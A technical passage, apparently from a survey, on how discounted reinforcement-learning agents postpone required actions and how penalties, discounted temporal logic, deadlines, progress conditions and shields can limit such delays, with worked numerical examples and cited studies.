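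The charge can also be too high. If the nearest station has a fee of 10 and one a step further away has a fee of 2, an agent will choose the nearest station when w is above about 8. The designer might well want this if a step of delay did that much harm.

The expected harm may be below the threshold, though. Suppose the contaminated robot has a 0.1% chance of spoiling a sample at each step, a sample is worth 50, and the fee is 10. The expected harm is 0.05 per step, but at γ = 0.99 the robot saves 0.10 by waiting one step, so a charge equal to the harm doesn't stop the delay. At γ = 0.999 the robot saves only 0.01, and the same charge is enough. If the designer chose 0.99 for convenience, the charge has to exceed the expected harm to offset the effect of that choice.

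### Charges that rise

A robot becomes contaminated repeatedly, so each new contamination should start a new penalty. *Optimal Strategy Synthesis for Request-Response Games* (Horn, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) studies obligations of this form. An opponent can make requests, and a controller must eventually answer every one. For each type of request, a clock counts the steps since the earliest unanswered request of that type. The penalty at each step rises with the clocks, and the controller tries to keep the long-run average penalty low.

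In one example, the opponent can request either or both of two services, and the controller, which can answer only one at a time, alternates between them. If the opponent always requests both and the penalty equals the waiting time, play settles into a ten-step loop with a total penalty of 56, an average of 5.6 per step.

Horn and colleagues prove that if the controller can answer every request at all, it has an optimal strategy with finite memory. They also prove that any strategy with a finite average penalty answers every request. If a request stayed open forever, its penalty would keep growing and so would the average. (The converse fails, because a controller that takes longer and longer can answer every request and still have an infinite average penalty.)

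The penalty has to keep rising while a request stays open. Horn and colleagues give an example with a flat penalty for each step that a request is open. The controller has to go round two loops infinitely often, and one trip round the left loop incurs more penalty than two trips round the right. It can always lower its average penalty by going left less often, so no finite-memory strategy is optimal.

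We can see the difference in the two-action example. The agent's score is its average reward minus its average penalty, and each b immediately opens a request for another b. Suppose the agent chooses b at every nth step.

- With a flat penalty of 0.1 per step of waiting, it scores 0.9 − 0.9/n. A longer gap is always better.
- With a penalty of 0.0002 times the number of steps waited, it scores 1 − 1/n − 0.0001(n − 1). This is highest at n = 100.

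When the agent discounts, a rising charge has the further advantage that any rate of increase will eventually make the agent act. Suppose a single b loses 1, γ = 0.99, and the charge is 0.0001 for the first step of waiting, 0.0002 for the second and so on. Each step of delay saves 0.01, so the agent gains by waiting until the charge reaches 0.01, at the hundredth step, and then acts. A charge that keeps growing in this way will exceed the saving at some point, so a best policy exists and acts after a finite wait. A flat charge that is too low doesn't have this effect.

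How fast the penalty grows still matters. If it grows by only 0.000001 per step, the best policy is to wait about 10,000 steps, and an agent that never acts loses just 0.01 in total, which is within the usual tolerance.

An optimal average does not guarantee a short wait in these games either. Horn and colleagues prove a general bound on waiting times that is doubly exponential. In some games, even the best controller has to leave a request open for a time exponential in the number of request types, because the opponent can keep the controller busy.

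### Putting the discount inside the requirement

The designs so far leave "eventually" as it is and attach a price to delay. A designer can also replace it with a version that is worth less the longer the agent takes. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, use a logic in which requirements have values between 0 and 1 and each operator about time has a discount factor λ:

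- "Eventually p" is worth λⁿ if p first holds after n steps, and 0 if it never does.
- "Always p" is worth 1 − λⁿ if p first fails after n steps, and 1 if it never does.
- "p and q" is worth the smaller of the two values.

With discounting, if the only requirement is to decontaminate eventually, the best policy is to do it as soon as possible. Discounting also makes the requirement learnable. Alur and colleagues prove that a PAC algorithm exists for the discounted logic, though none can exist for ordinary "eventually". To come within 0.01 at a discount factor of λ = 0.99, their algorithm needs to consider only about the first 459 steps.

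Delay reappears when two requirements conflict. Suppose the robot should always work and should also eventually stop working. If it stops after k steps, it scores the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. The score is highest when both equal one half, which happens at about 69 steps for λ = 0.99 and 693 for λ = 0.999. A best policy exists and its delay is finite, but the length of the delay depends on λ, not on how urgent the task is.

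A requirement with more than one discount factor may have no best policy that an agent with finite memory can follow. In an example by Alur and colleagues, an agent takes a random number of steps to leave its starting state. It then chooses how long to stay in a second state before moving to a third for good. It should begin a long stay in the second state early and also reach the third state early.

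Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 for the delay before the stay begins and 0.99 for everything else. The agent's score is the smaller of two values, the value of the stay and the value of reaching the third state, so it does best to stay until they are about equal. If the agent took 10 steps to leave the starting state, the best stay is about 127 steps, and if it took 50, about 475. A later start reduces the first value much more than the second, so the agent has to stay longer to make them equal, which postpones the last part of its task further.

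The agent can be stuck at the start for any number of steps, so it needs a counter with no upper limit to play optimally. If both discount factors were 0.99, the best stay would be about 69 steps however long the agent had been stuck. Alur and colleagues prove, by translating the requirement into a reward machine, that some policy with finite memory is always optimal when all the discount factors are equal.

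When an agent is required to choose b infinitely often, the logic can reward it both for choosing b more times and for leaving shorter gaps between those choices. But if both discount factors are 0.99, an agent that chooses b for its first 459 steps and then never again still scores 0.99 out of 1, because the logic discounts the endless gap that follows.

If the agent has other rewards, a designer who uses the logic must still give the requirement enough weight against them. Suppose the designer adds B times the value of "eventually b" to the two-action agent's ordinary reward, with 0.99 as the discount factor for both. Doing b for the first time after n steps then gains B × 0.99ⁿ from the added term and loses 0.99ⁿ of ordinary reward. The agent acts promptly if B is greater than 1 and postpones if it is less, just as with a simple bonus.

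### Scoring by the average

Under long-run average reward, no single step affects the average, so an agent gains nothing by postponing a single low-reward action. As the second section explained, the two-action agent can choose b at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and still average 1. It then chooses b only 20 times in the first million steps, and after the twentieth b it waits more than half a million steps to choose b again.

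Other settings also reward delay. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) describes a game in which a player gets the full average by delaying a required visit longer and longer, and no finite-memory strategy achieves this average. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives a general recipe for MDPs. In each round, the agent first does what the obligation requires, then follows the policy with the best average for long enough to make the interruption's effect on the average negligible. The standard for "negligible" gets stricter over time, so later rounds have to be longer.

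A designer can get regular visits by accepting slightly less than the best average. In an example from *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026), one visit every hundred steps, forever, comes within 0.01 of the best average. This is more useful than the policy with the best average, under which the gaps between visits keep growing. However, regular visits don't earn a higher average, and delaying their start by any finite time doesn't change it.

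As the previous section described, Kazemi and colleagues inspect the agent at random to produce policies that keep visiting. The agent earns less reward during an inspection, which amounts to the same penalty for each step it waits. Answering late postpones the next inspection, because a new one can't start until the agent has dealt with the current one. But the penalty is so high that each step of delay loses the agent more reward than the postponement saves.

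Their learning algorithm needs every state of the model to be reachable from every other, so the method also lets the agent cancel an inspection by taking a penalty. Suppose 1.5 is deducted from the reward during an inspection. If the two-action agent answers with b, it earns 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 in that step. If cancelling loses it only 1, it cancels every inspection and never chooses b, so the penalty has to exceed 1.5 in this example. With inspections at probability 0.05 per step, the penalty used in the general proof would be above 49, and the experiments used values from 50 to 100. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty always exists, but the proof doesn't give a single number that works for every MDP.

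### When the price is wrong

All these designs turn the obligation, at least in part, into a choice between doing what is required and losing some reward. An agent that maximises reward will accept that loss whenever complying would lose it more.

Suppose a designer charges the robot 0.02 per step until it decontaminates, which is twice the threshold for a fee of 1 at γ = 0.99. If the station's fee then rises to 3, the threshold becomes 0.03. Decontaminating at once loses the robot 3, while paying the charge forever loses it 2, so its best policy is never to go unless something else requires the visit. If the visit is also an obligation that ranks above reward, the robot has to go eventually, but it again has no best policy. To come within 0.01 of the bound, it has to wait 459 steps.

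Rewards and penalties also affect how often the obligation arises. If a robot received a reward of 5 for each decontamination and a penalty of 3, it would gain by contaminating itself on purpose. A penalty for every contaminated step would instead give it a reason to stay out of the dirty laboratory. Hahn and colleagues prevent deliberate contamination by rewarding the visit to the dirty laboratory instead of the decontamination. The robot's promise to keep visiting both laboratories prevents it from avoiding the dirty one.

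A designer can allow for some error by setting a flat charge well above the threshold. This does no harm if the agent can act at once, because it then never incurs the charge. It is riskier when the agent has to travel or choose between stations, since too high a charge makes it accept too high a fee to save a step. A rising charge ends the delay even if the designer misjudges the fee. If the charge grows by 0.0001 per step, the robot still goes when the fee triples from 1 to 3, though its best wait lengthens from about 100 steps to about 300.

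## What do deadlines and progress conditions rule out?

The designs in the previous section mostly still require the agent to act "eventually", but reduce its reward if it delays. A designer can instead tighten the requirement, most simply by setting a deadline, so that an agent that waits too long violates it.

### Adding a countdown

Suppose the two-action agent must choose b at least once in any 50 consecutive steps. To enforce this, the designer adds a countdown to the state. It starts at 49, falls by one whenever the agent chooses a, and returns to 49 whenever the agent chooses b. When it reaches 0, action a is no longer available. The deadline turns the requirement to choose b eventually into a safety property. The result is an ordinary MDP with 50 states, so a best policy exists.

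The best policy is to choose a 49 times, then b, and repeat. The first b can come no later than step 50, the second no later than step 100, and so on, and each b loses less the later it comes. This policy puts every b at its latest permitted step, so no other policy can lose less. At γ = 0.99 it loses

0.99⁴⁹ + 0.99⁹⁹ + 0.99¹⁴⁹ + … = 0.99⁴⁹/(1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 1.55.

| Longest permitted gap between b's | Loss of the best policy | Its value |
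|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 9.55 | 90.45 |
| 50 steps | 1.55 | 98.45 |
| 100 steps | 0.58 | 99.42 |
| 200 steps | 0.16 | 99.84 |
| 461 steps | 0.0099 | 99.99 |
| No limit | No best policy | Bound of 100 |

The last deadline in the table produces the same cycle of 460 a's and one b that came within a tolerance of 0.01 in the second section. But a designer who sets a deadline chooses how long the agent will wait and can read off the lost reward, instead of having to work out the wait from a tolerance.

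### Always at the last moment

A deadline limits how long the agent can delay but doesn't remove its reason to delay. The two-action agent uses all 50 steps every time, whereas people who set deadlines often expect most of the work to arrive sooner. A designer who would like a b every ten steps, but sets the deadline at 50 because that is tolerable, will get one only every 50 steps.

A deadline may still be a great improvement. The contaminated robot had a 60% chance of spoiling a sample during its 917-step wait. If it has to decontaminate by step 50, the chance is about 5%. With the same deadline, an agent that has a 0.1% chance of ending after each step survives to choose its first b about 95% of the time.

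A designer can also combine a deadline with a penalty for waiting. If the station's fee rises and the penalty becomes too low to make the robot go at once, a 50-step deadline still makes it get there by step 50.

### When an attempt can fail

Leaving b until the last step is safe only if b always works. If it works nine times in ten, an agent that first tries it at step 50 misses the deadline 10% of the time. To miss it no more than once in a thousand, the agent has to allow for three attempts and start by step 48.

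If the agent has to succeed only once, a deadline can make the ranking from an earlier section work. Suppose the agent first maximises its probability of a successful b by step 50, and only then its reward. Every attempt it skips lowers that probability, if only from 1 − 10⁻⁵⁰ to 1 − 10⁻⁴⁹, so it tries at step 1 and keeps trying until it succeeds. Without a deadline, skipping an attempt would not change the probability.

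If the deadline recurs forever, the same ranking no longer favours policies that try to meet it. Fifty attempts in a row can all fail, so over an endless run every policy has probability 0 of meeting every deadline. The policies are then ranked by reward alone, which makes "always a" the best. The designer can avoid this by requiring, say, a 99.9% chance of meeting each deadline separately.

A deadline can also end delays that have nothing to do with discounting. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) plans routes for a robot that minimises the cost of the worst single step on its way to a goal. Once the robot has taken a step that costs 20, further steps at 20 or less don't raise its worst cost. If every route to the goal passes through a gateway that costs 30, the robot can keep its worst cost at 20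 by looping forever on the near side. A best policy that reaches the goal exists, because the gateway costs 30 whenever the robot goes through it, but the usual calculation doesn't exclude looping.

Zhang and colleagues add a counter of the steps remaining, which starts at 200, and a penalty of 1,000,000 if the counter runs out. Raising the worst cost from 20 to 30 is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of running out by more than about one in 100,000. In their grid world, moves go astray between 10% and 30% of the time, and the robot can choose between a gateway that costs 90 and one that costs 30. In the run they show, the robot takes the gateway that costs 30 and reaches the goal after 28 moves.

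This robot had no reason to use all 200 steps. It loses the same reward whether it crosses early or late, and crossing early leaves spare steps in case it slips. The two-action agent loses less reward the longer it delays, so it uses the whole allowance unless b can fail.

### Bigger models and impossible dates

A countdown multiplies the number of states. The office patrol that Hahn and colleagues tested had 876 states, and a 50-step countdown could raise this to 43,800. Three obligations with separate 50-step countdowns could multiply the number of states by 125,000.

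A single obligation needs only one countdown, however many requests are waiting. Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues (2019) study deadlines of this kind, called window objectives, in *Life is Random, Time is Not*. A window opens when a request arrives and closes when the system answers it. When the oldest open window closes, all the windows that opened after it close too, so their model has to track only the oldest. Without this shortcut, the model's size would grow exponentially with the length of the deadline.

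Deadlines can also apply to the reward itself, with a window that closes once the average reward since it opened reaches a target. The state then has to include a running total as well as a countdown. With a 50-step window and whole-number rewards between −10 and 10, this multiplies the number of states by about 25,000. For deadlines on requests, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the highest achievable probability of never missing one. For deadlines on reward that apply from the start, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient algorithm is very unlikely to exist.

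Some deadlines are impossible to meet. If the decontamination station is 60 steps away, no policy can reach it in 50. The designer can check for this in advance by deleting every state from which the countdown might run out no matter what the agent does, then seeing whether the starting state remains.

Missing a deadline can also leave the agent with less reason to act than having no deadline would. Suppose the agent must choose b within 50 steps. If it hasn't done so by step 50, it has permanently broken the requirement. An agent that ranks this requirement first can no longer improve its chance of meeting it, so it chooses a forever. The designer therefore needs to specify what happens after a miss, for instance that a new 50-step countdown begins.

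*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that automatically repairs an agent's requirements when the environment stops behaving as the designer assumed. The shield weakens the agent's goals only when necessary, and as little as possible, so that the agent can still meet them. In tests on a mine pump and the Atari game Seaquest, agents with this shield kept near-optimal reward and complied perfectly with their specifications.

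Automatic repair could be risky with deadlines, though. If the robot gets an extension whenever it is too far from the station to arrive on time, it can gain by staying away until it can no longer meet the original deadline. The designer should grant an extension only if the deadline was impossible for the robot to meet from the start.

### Limits without a number

A designer may want some limit on the wait without being able to say what it is. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi point out in *From Liveness to Promptness* that the right limit may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, or may change when the system changes. They add that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within k steps" for some unknown k.

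Several requirements try to capture this. For the obligation to choose b infinitely often, they and the ordinary deadline are as follows:

- Deadline: the agent chooses b at least once in any 50 consecutive steps. Brihaye and colleagues call this a direct fixed window.
- Late deadline: the same holds from some point on, and that point may differ from run to run. They call this a fixed window.
- Prompt requirement: there is some number k such that no wait exceeds k on any run that the policy can produce. This is how Prompt-LTL, the logic that Kupferman and colleagues introduced, treats its extra operator.
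- Finitary requirement: each run has its own number k, which its waits exceed only finitely often. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, in *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives*, use this definition, and the bounded window of Brihaye and colleagues amounts to the same thing here.

The deadline is the strongest of the four requirements, because any policy that meets it meets the others too. The finitary requirement is the weakest, but it still implies that the agent chooses b infinitely often. Neither the late deadline nor the prompt requirement implies the other, as the table shows. An entry is "yes" if the policy meets the requirement with probability 1 or, for the prompt requirement, on every run.

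| Policy | Deadline of 50 | Late deadline of 50 | Prompt | Finitary | Infinitely often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b at every 50th step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| b at every millionth step | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a until a 1-in-100 draw comes up, then b at every tenth step | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| b with probability 0.01 at every step | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| b at steps 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on | No | No | No | No | Yes |

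In the last row, each wait is one step longer than the one before. The agent chooses b 1,413 times in the first million steps and never stops choosing it, but its waits eventually exceed any fixed limit. All four requirements rule this policy out. Chatterjee and colleagues give a similar example with an opponent who delays the answer by k steps in round k. Every request gets an answer, but the finitary requirement fails.

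An overseer can detect violations of some of these requirements but not others. The agent in the last row first breaks the 50-step deadline at step 1,325, and its record shows this. No finite record can show that it has broken the prompt or finitary requirement, because neither sets a specific limit and a longer one would always fit the waits so far. These two requirements are stronger than "infinitely often" but just as hard to refute from a log.

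#### Chance and finite memory

The random policy in the fourth row also fails all four requirements, although its chance of acting never falls. With a 1% chance of b at each step, about 60% of waits contain at least 50 a's in a row. Only about one wait in 23,000 contains at least a thousand, but an endless run includes infinitely many waits that long. Brihaye and colleagues give a three-state example in which the underlying requirement holds on every run, yet for any limit on the wait, the probability that all waits stay within it from some point on is 0.

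Chance also explains the third row. The agent almost surely starts its regular b's at some point, so each run has a longest wait, but no single limit covers every run. If an opponent controlled everything outside the policy and the agent could still keep its waits bounded, one limit would cover every run. For window objectives about requests and answers, this limit is at most the number of states in the game.

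As the third section explained, a deterministic agent with finite memory can only count so far before it repeats itself. If such an agent does choose b infinitely often, and nothing outside it affects the wait, its waits therefore have a limit automatically. Kupferman and colleagues use a similar argument to design systems that respond promptly to outside inputs:

1. The system colours every step green or red, as well as doing its normal work.
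2. It has to change colour infinitely often, and it has to fulfil every prompt obligation within two blocks of colour.
3. Suppose the system has n states and keeps one colour for more than n + 1 steps. It must then have repeated a state, so on some run it could keep that colour forever, which step 2 forbids.
4. Each block therefore lasts at most n + 1 steps, and no wait exceeds 2n + 2.

A designer can therefore require promptness without guessing the limit, and the problem stays in the same complexity class as for ordinary LTL. However, the resulting limit may have little practical use. It is 514 steps for a system with 8 bits of memory and about 8.6 billion for one with 32 bits.

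#### Which limits bring back a best policy

Of the four requirements, only the ordinary deadline gives the two-action agent a best policy under discounting. Under the prompt and finitary requirements, the agent may choose b at every nth step for any n, and a larger n always scores higher. Under the late deadline, it can delay the start of its regular b's by any number of steps. Under these three requirements, the bound on its value is still 100, and no permitted policy reaches it.

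With long-run average reward, requiring waits to have a limit without specifying the limit even removes the best policy that existed before. The policy in the last row of the table averages 1, the highest possible. Any policy whose waits stay within k steps averages at most 1 − 1/k, so the requirement excludes it. If k can be any number, the agent can always do slightly better with a larger one. With k fixed at 50, the best average is 0.98, and choosing b at every 50th step achieves it.

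A designer who wants an optimal policy has to set a specific deadline, though this isn't necessary just to rule out ever-growing waits. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies more flexible limits, combining window conditions that must hold on every run with others that need only hold with probability 1.

### Plans that have to make progress

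The replanning agent in the third section always had a plan to choose b, but its first b was always 917 steps away. Ding, Lazar and Belta (2012), in *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Control for Finite Deterministic Systems*, prevent this without setting a date. Their controller also makes a new plan at every step and carries out only the first move, because the rewards around it keep changing. But each new plan has to improve on the last:

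1. Before it starts, the controller pairs the system's states with the automaton's and computes the distance from each pair to the nearest accepting state that it can keep coming back to.
2. At each step, it looks for the N-step plan that collects the most visible reward, but the plan must end at a smaller distance than the previous plan did.
3. Once a plan includes an accepting state, the next plan has to reach one a step sooner.
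4. When the controller arrives at an accepting state, it starts again with a plan that only has to end somewhere from which it can still comply.

A finite system has only finitely many possible distances to an accepting state, so if the end of the plan keeps getting closer, it must eventually reach one. From then on, the third rule works as a countdown. Only the end of the plan has to get closer, so the system itself may move away from its goal for a while to collect reward.

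In the two-action example, suppose the state just after a b is accepting and every other state is one step away. With N = 4, the controller first plans four a's. Its next plan has to end closer to the goal, so it plans three a's and a b. In the next three plans, the b moves to third place, then second, then first. The controller therefore chooses b at every fifth step. With N = 49, it chooses b at every 50th step, exactly as under the deadline. In general, if there are M different distances, the wait is at most M + N − 1 steps, so the length of the plans and the layout of the system limit the wait even though the designer hasn't set a deadline.

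Ding and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated robot in a grid of 100 locations. The robot had to keep visiting a base, a survey site and a recharging point in the right order, avoid unsafe places, and collect rewards that appeared at random and faded. The paired model had 1,200 states, and each plan covered four steps. The robot reached an accepting state after 55 steps, and each step took one to three seconds to compute. Over 100 steps, the robot also collected more reward than it did under an earlier controller that carried out each plan in full before making another, because the new controller reacted to new rewards sooner.

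The guarantee depends on the system being deterministic and on the controller storing where its last plan ended. In a deterministic system, the controller can always find a better plan by dropping the first move of its last plan and adding another at the end. If the robot slips, that plan may no longer be available. In the two-action example with N = 4, a controller that reboots every four steps loses its record of where the last plan ended, so it starts again each time with a plan of four a's and never chooses b.

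### A minimum chance of acting

An agent with no reliable memory can still make progress if the designer requires it to choose b with at least some fixed probability p at every step. This also restores a best policy, which in the two-action example is to choose b with probability exactly p. In a larger MDP, the designer can build the requirement into the actions, so that whatever the agent selects, the required action replaces it with probability p. The result is again an ordinary MDP.

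With p = 0.02, the agent chooses b once every 50 steps on average and loses 2, slightly more than the 1.55 it loses under the deadline. About 36% of its waits contain at least 50 a's in a row, and some wait will eventually exceed any fixed limit.

The method works less well when the required act takes several steps. Suppose the station is ten steps away, the robot steps towards it with probability 0.02, and any other choice takes it back to where it started. The robot then has to choose the right step ten times in a row, and the probability of doing so on any given attempt is 0.02¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷. It will almost surely arrive eventually, but only after about 10¹⁷ steps on average. A better design has the robot decide at random, at each step before the trip, whether to begin it, and then finish any trip it begins.

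### A shield that keeps count

The shields discussed earlier only block actions that might break a requirement, so they can't ensure that the agent eventually does what it has to do. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that also pushes the agent towards doing it. The shield is applied to an already trained policy and requires a list of the possible transitions, but not their probabilities or the rewards.

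The shield uses three lists that an algorithm works out from the requirement. One contains actions the agent must never take, another actions it must eventually stop taking, and the third groups of actions it must keep choosing from as long as it keeps getting the chance. For each group, the shield counts the chances the agent has passed up since it last took one of the actions. It multiplies this count by an enforcement strength g, adds the result to the probabilities of the group's actions, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ and rescales again.

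Suppose the two-action agent's own policy almost always chooses a, with g = 0.01 and θ = 0.05. After n a's in a row, the shield gives b a probability of about 0.01n/(1 + 0.01n), or zero if this is below the threshold. The agent chooses b within 14 steps about half the time. After 1,900 a's in a row, the probability of a is down to 0.05, so the shield removes a and the agent has to choose b. The threshold therefore limits the wait, which a fixed chance of acting doesn't, but the limit is far longer than the typical wait.

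Anand and colleagues tested the shield on 383 randomly generated grids, with 100,000 steps on each. The robot's policy maximised average reward, and the shield had to keep the robot returning to a required region. They compared the shield with making the policy more random. At similar levels of reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often, because it headed there directly while the other robot wandered until it arrived by chance. A higher g produced more visits and less reward, especially when the rewards were far from the region. They could not compare their shield with the closest existing ones, because the tools were not accessible.

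They also prove that if the agent can meet the requirement from every state, then for any ε, some settings of g and θ keep its discounted reward within ε of what it earned before. These settings protect the reward by letting the agent wait, so they don't avoid the problem in the second section, where staying very close to the best reward required a long wait.

When the agent discounts reward, Anand and colleagues suggest keeping g very low at first and raising it later. This does perform well on both objectives, as they say, but it is the same kind of policy that Hahn and colleagues call seldom satisfactory in practice. Adjusting g while the agent runs seems more useful when the designer ties it to need, for instance by raising g when the robot's battery is low.

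### A reward that is good enough

A designer can also set a reward threshold instead of asking for the maximum (see the second section). Bansal and colleagues turn the threshold into an automaton, so that an algorithm can treat it like any other requirement. The automaton keeps a running balance of the rewards against the threshold. It accepts once the balance is so high that no later losses can bring the total below the threshold.

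To keep the number of possible balances finite, the automaton rounds down at every step. Any strategy the algorithm finds therefore reaches the threshold, but the algorithm may miss one that barely reaches it. Higher precision needs more states. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of about 0.992 and a rounding error below 0.01, the automaton has on the order of two million states.

A threshold sets an earliest date for acting but no latest one. Suppose the two-action agent has to choose b once and score at least 99.5. It can't choose b until it has chosen a 69 times, because an earlier b would lose more than 0.5. It can choose b at any step after that, since waiting only raises its score. Even when the agent has enough reward to choose b at every step from then on and still meet the threshold, the threshold doesn't require it to start.

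A reward threshold is more useful alongside a deadline. If a designer needs b infinitely often and a reward of at least 99 out of a possible 100, the shortest deadline that allows both is 70 steps. Choosing b at every 70th step loses 0.99, while choosing it at every 69th loses 1.01, which is too much.
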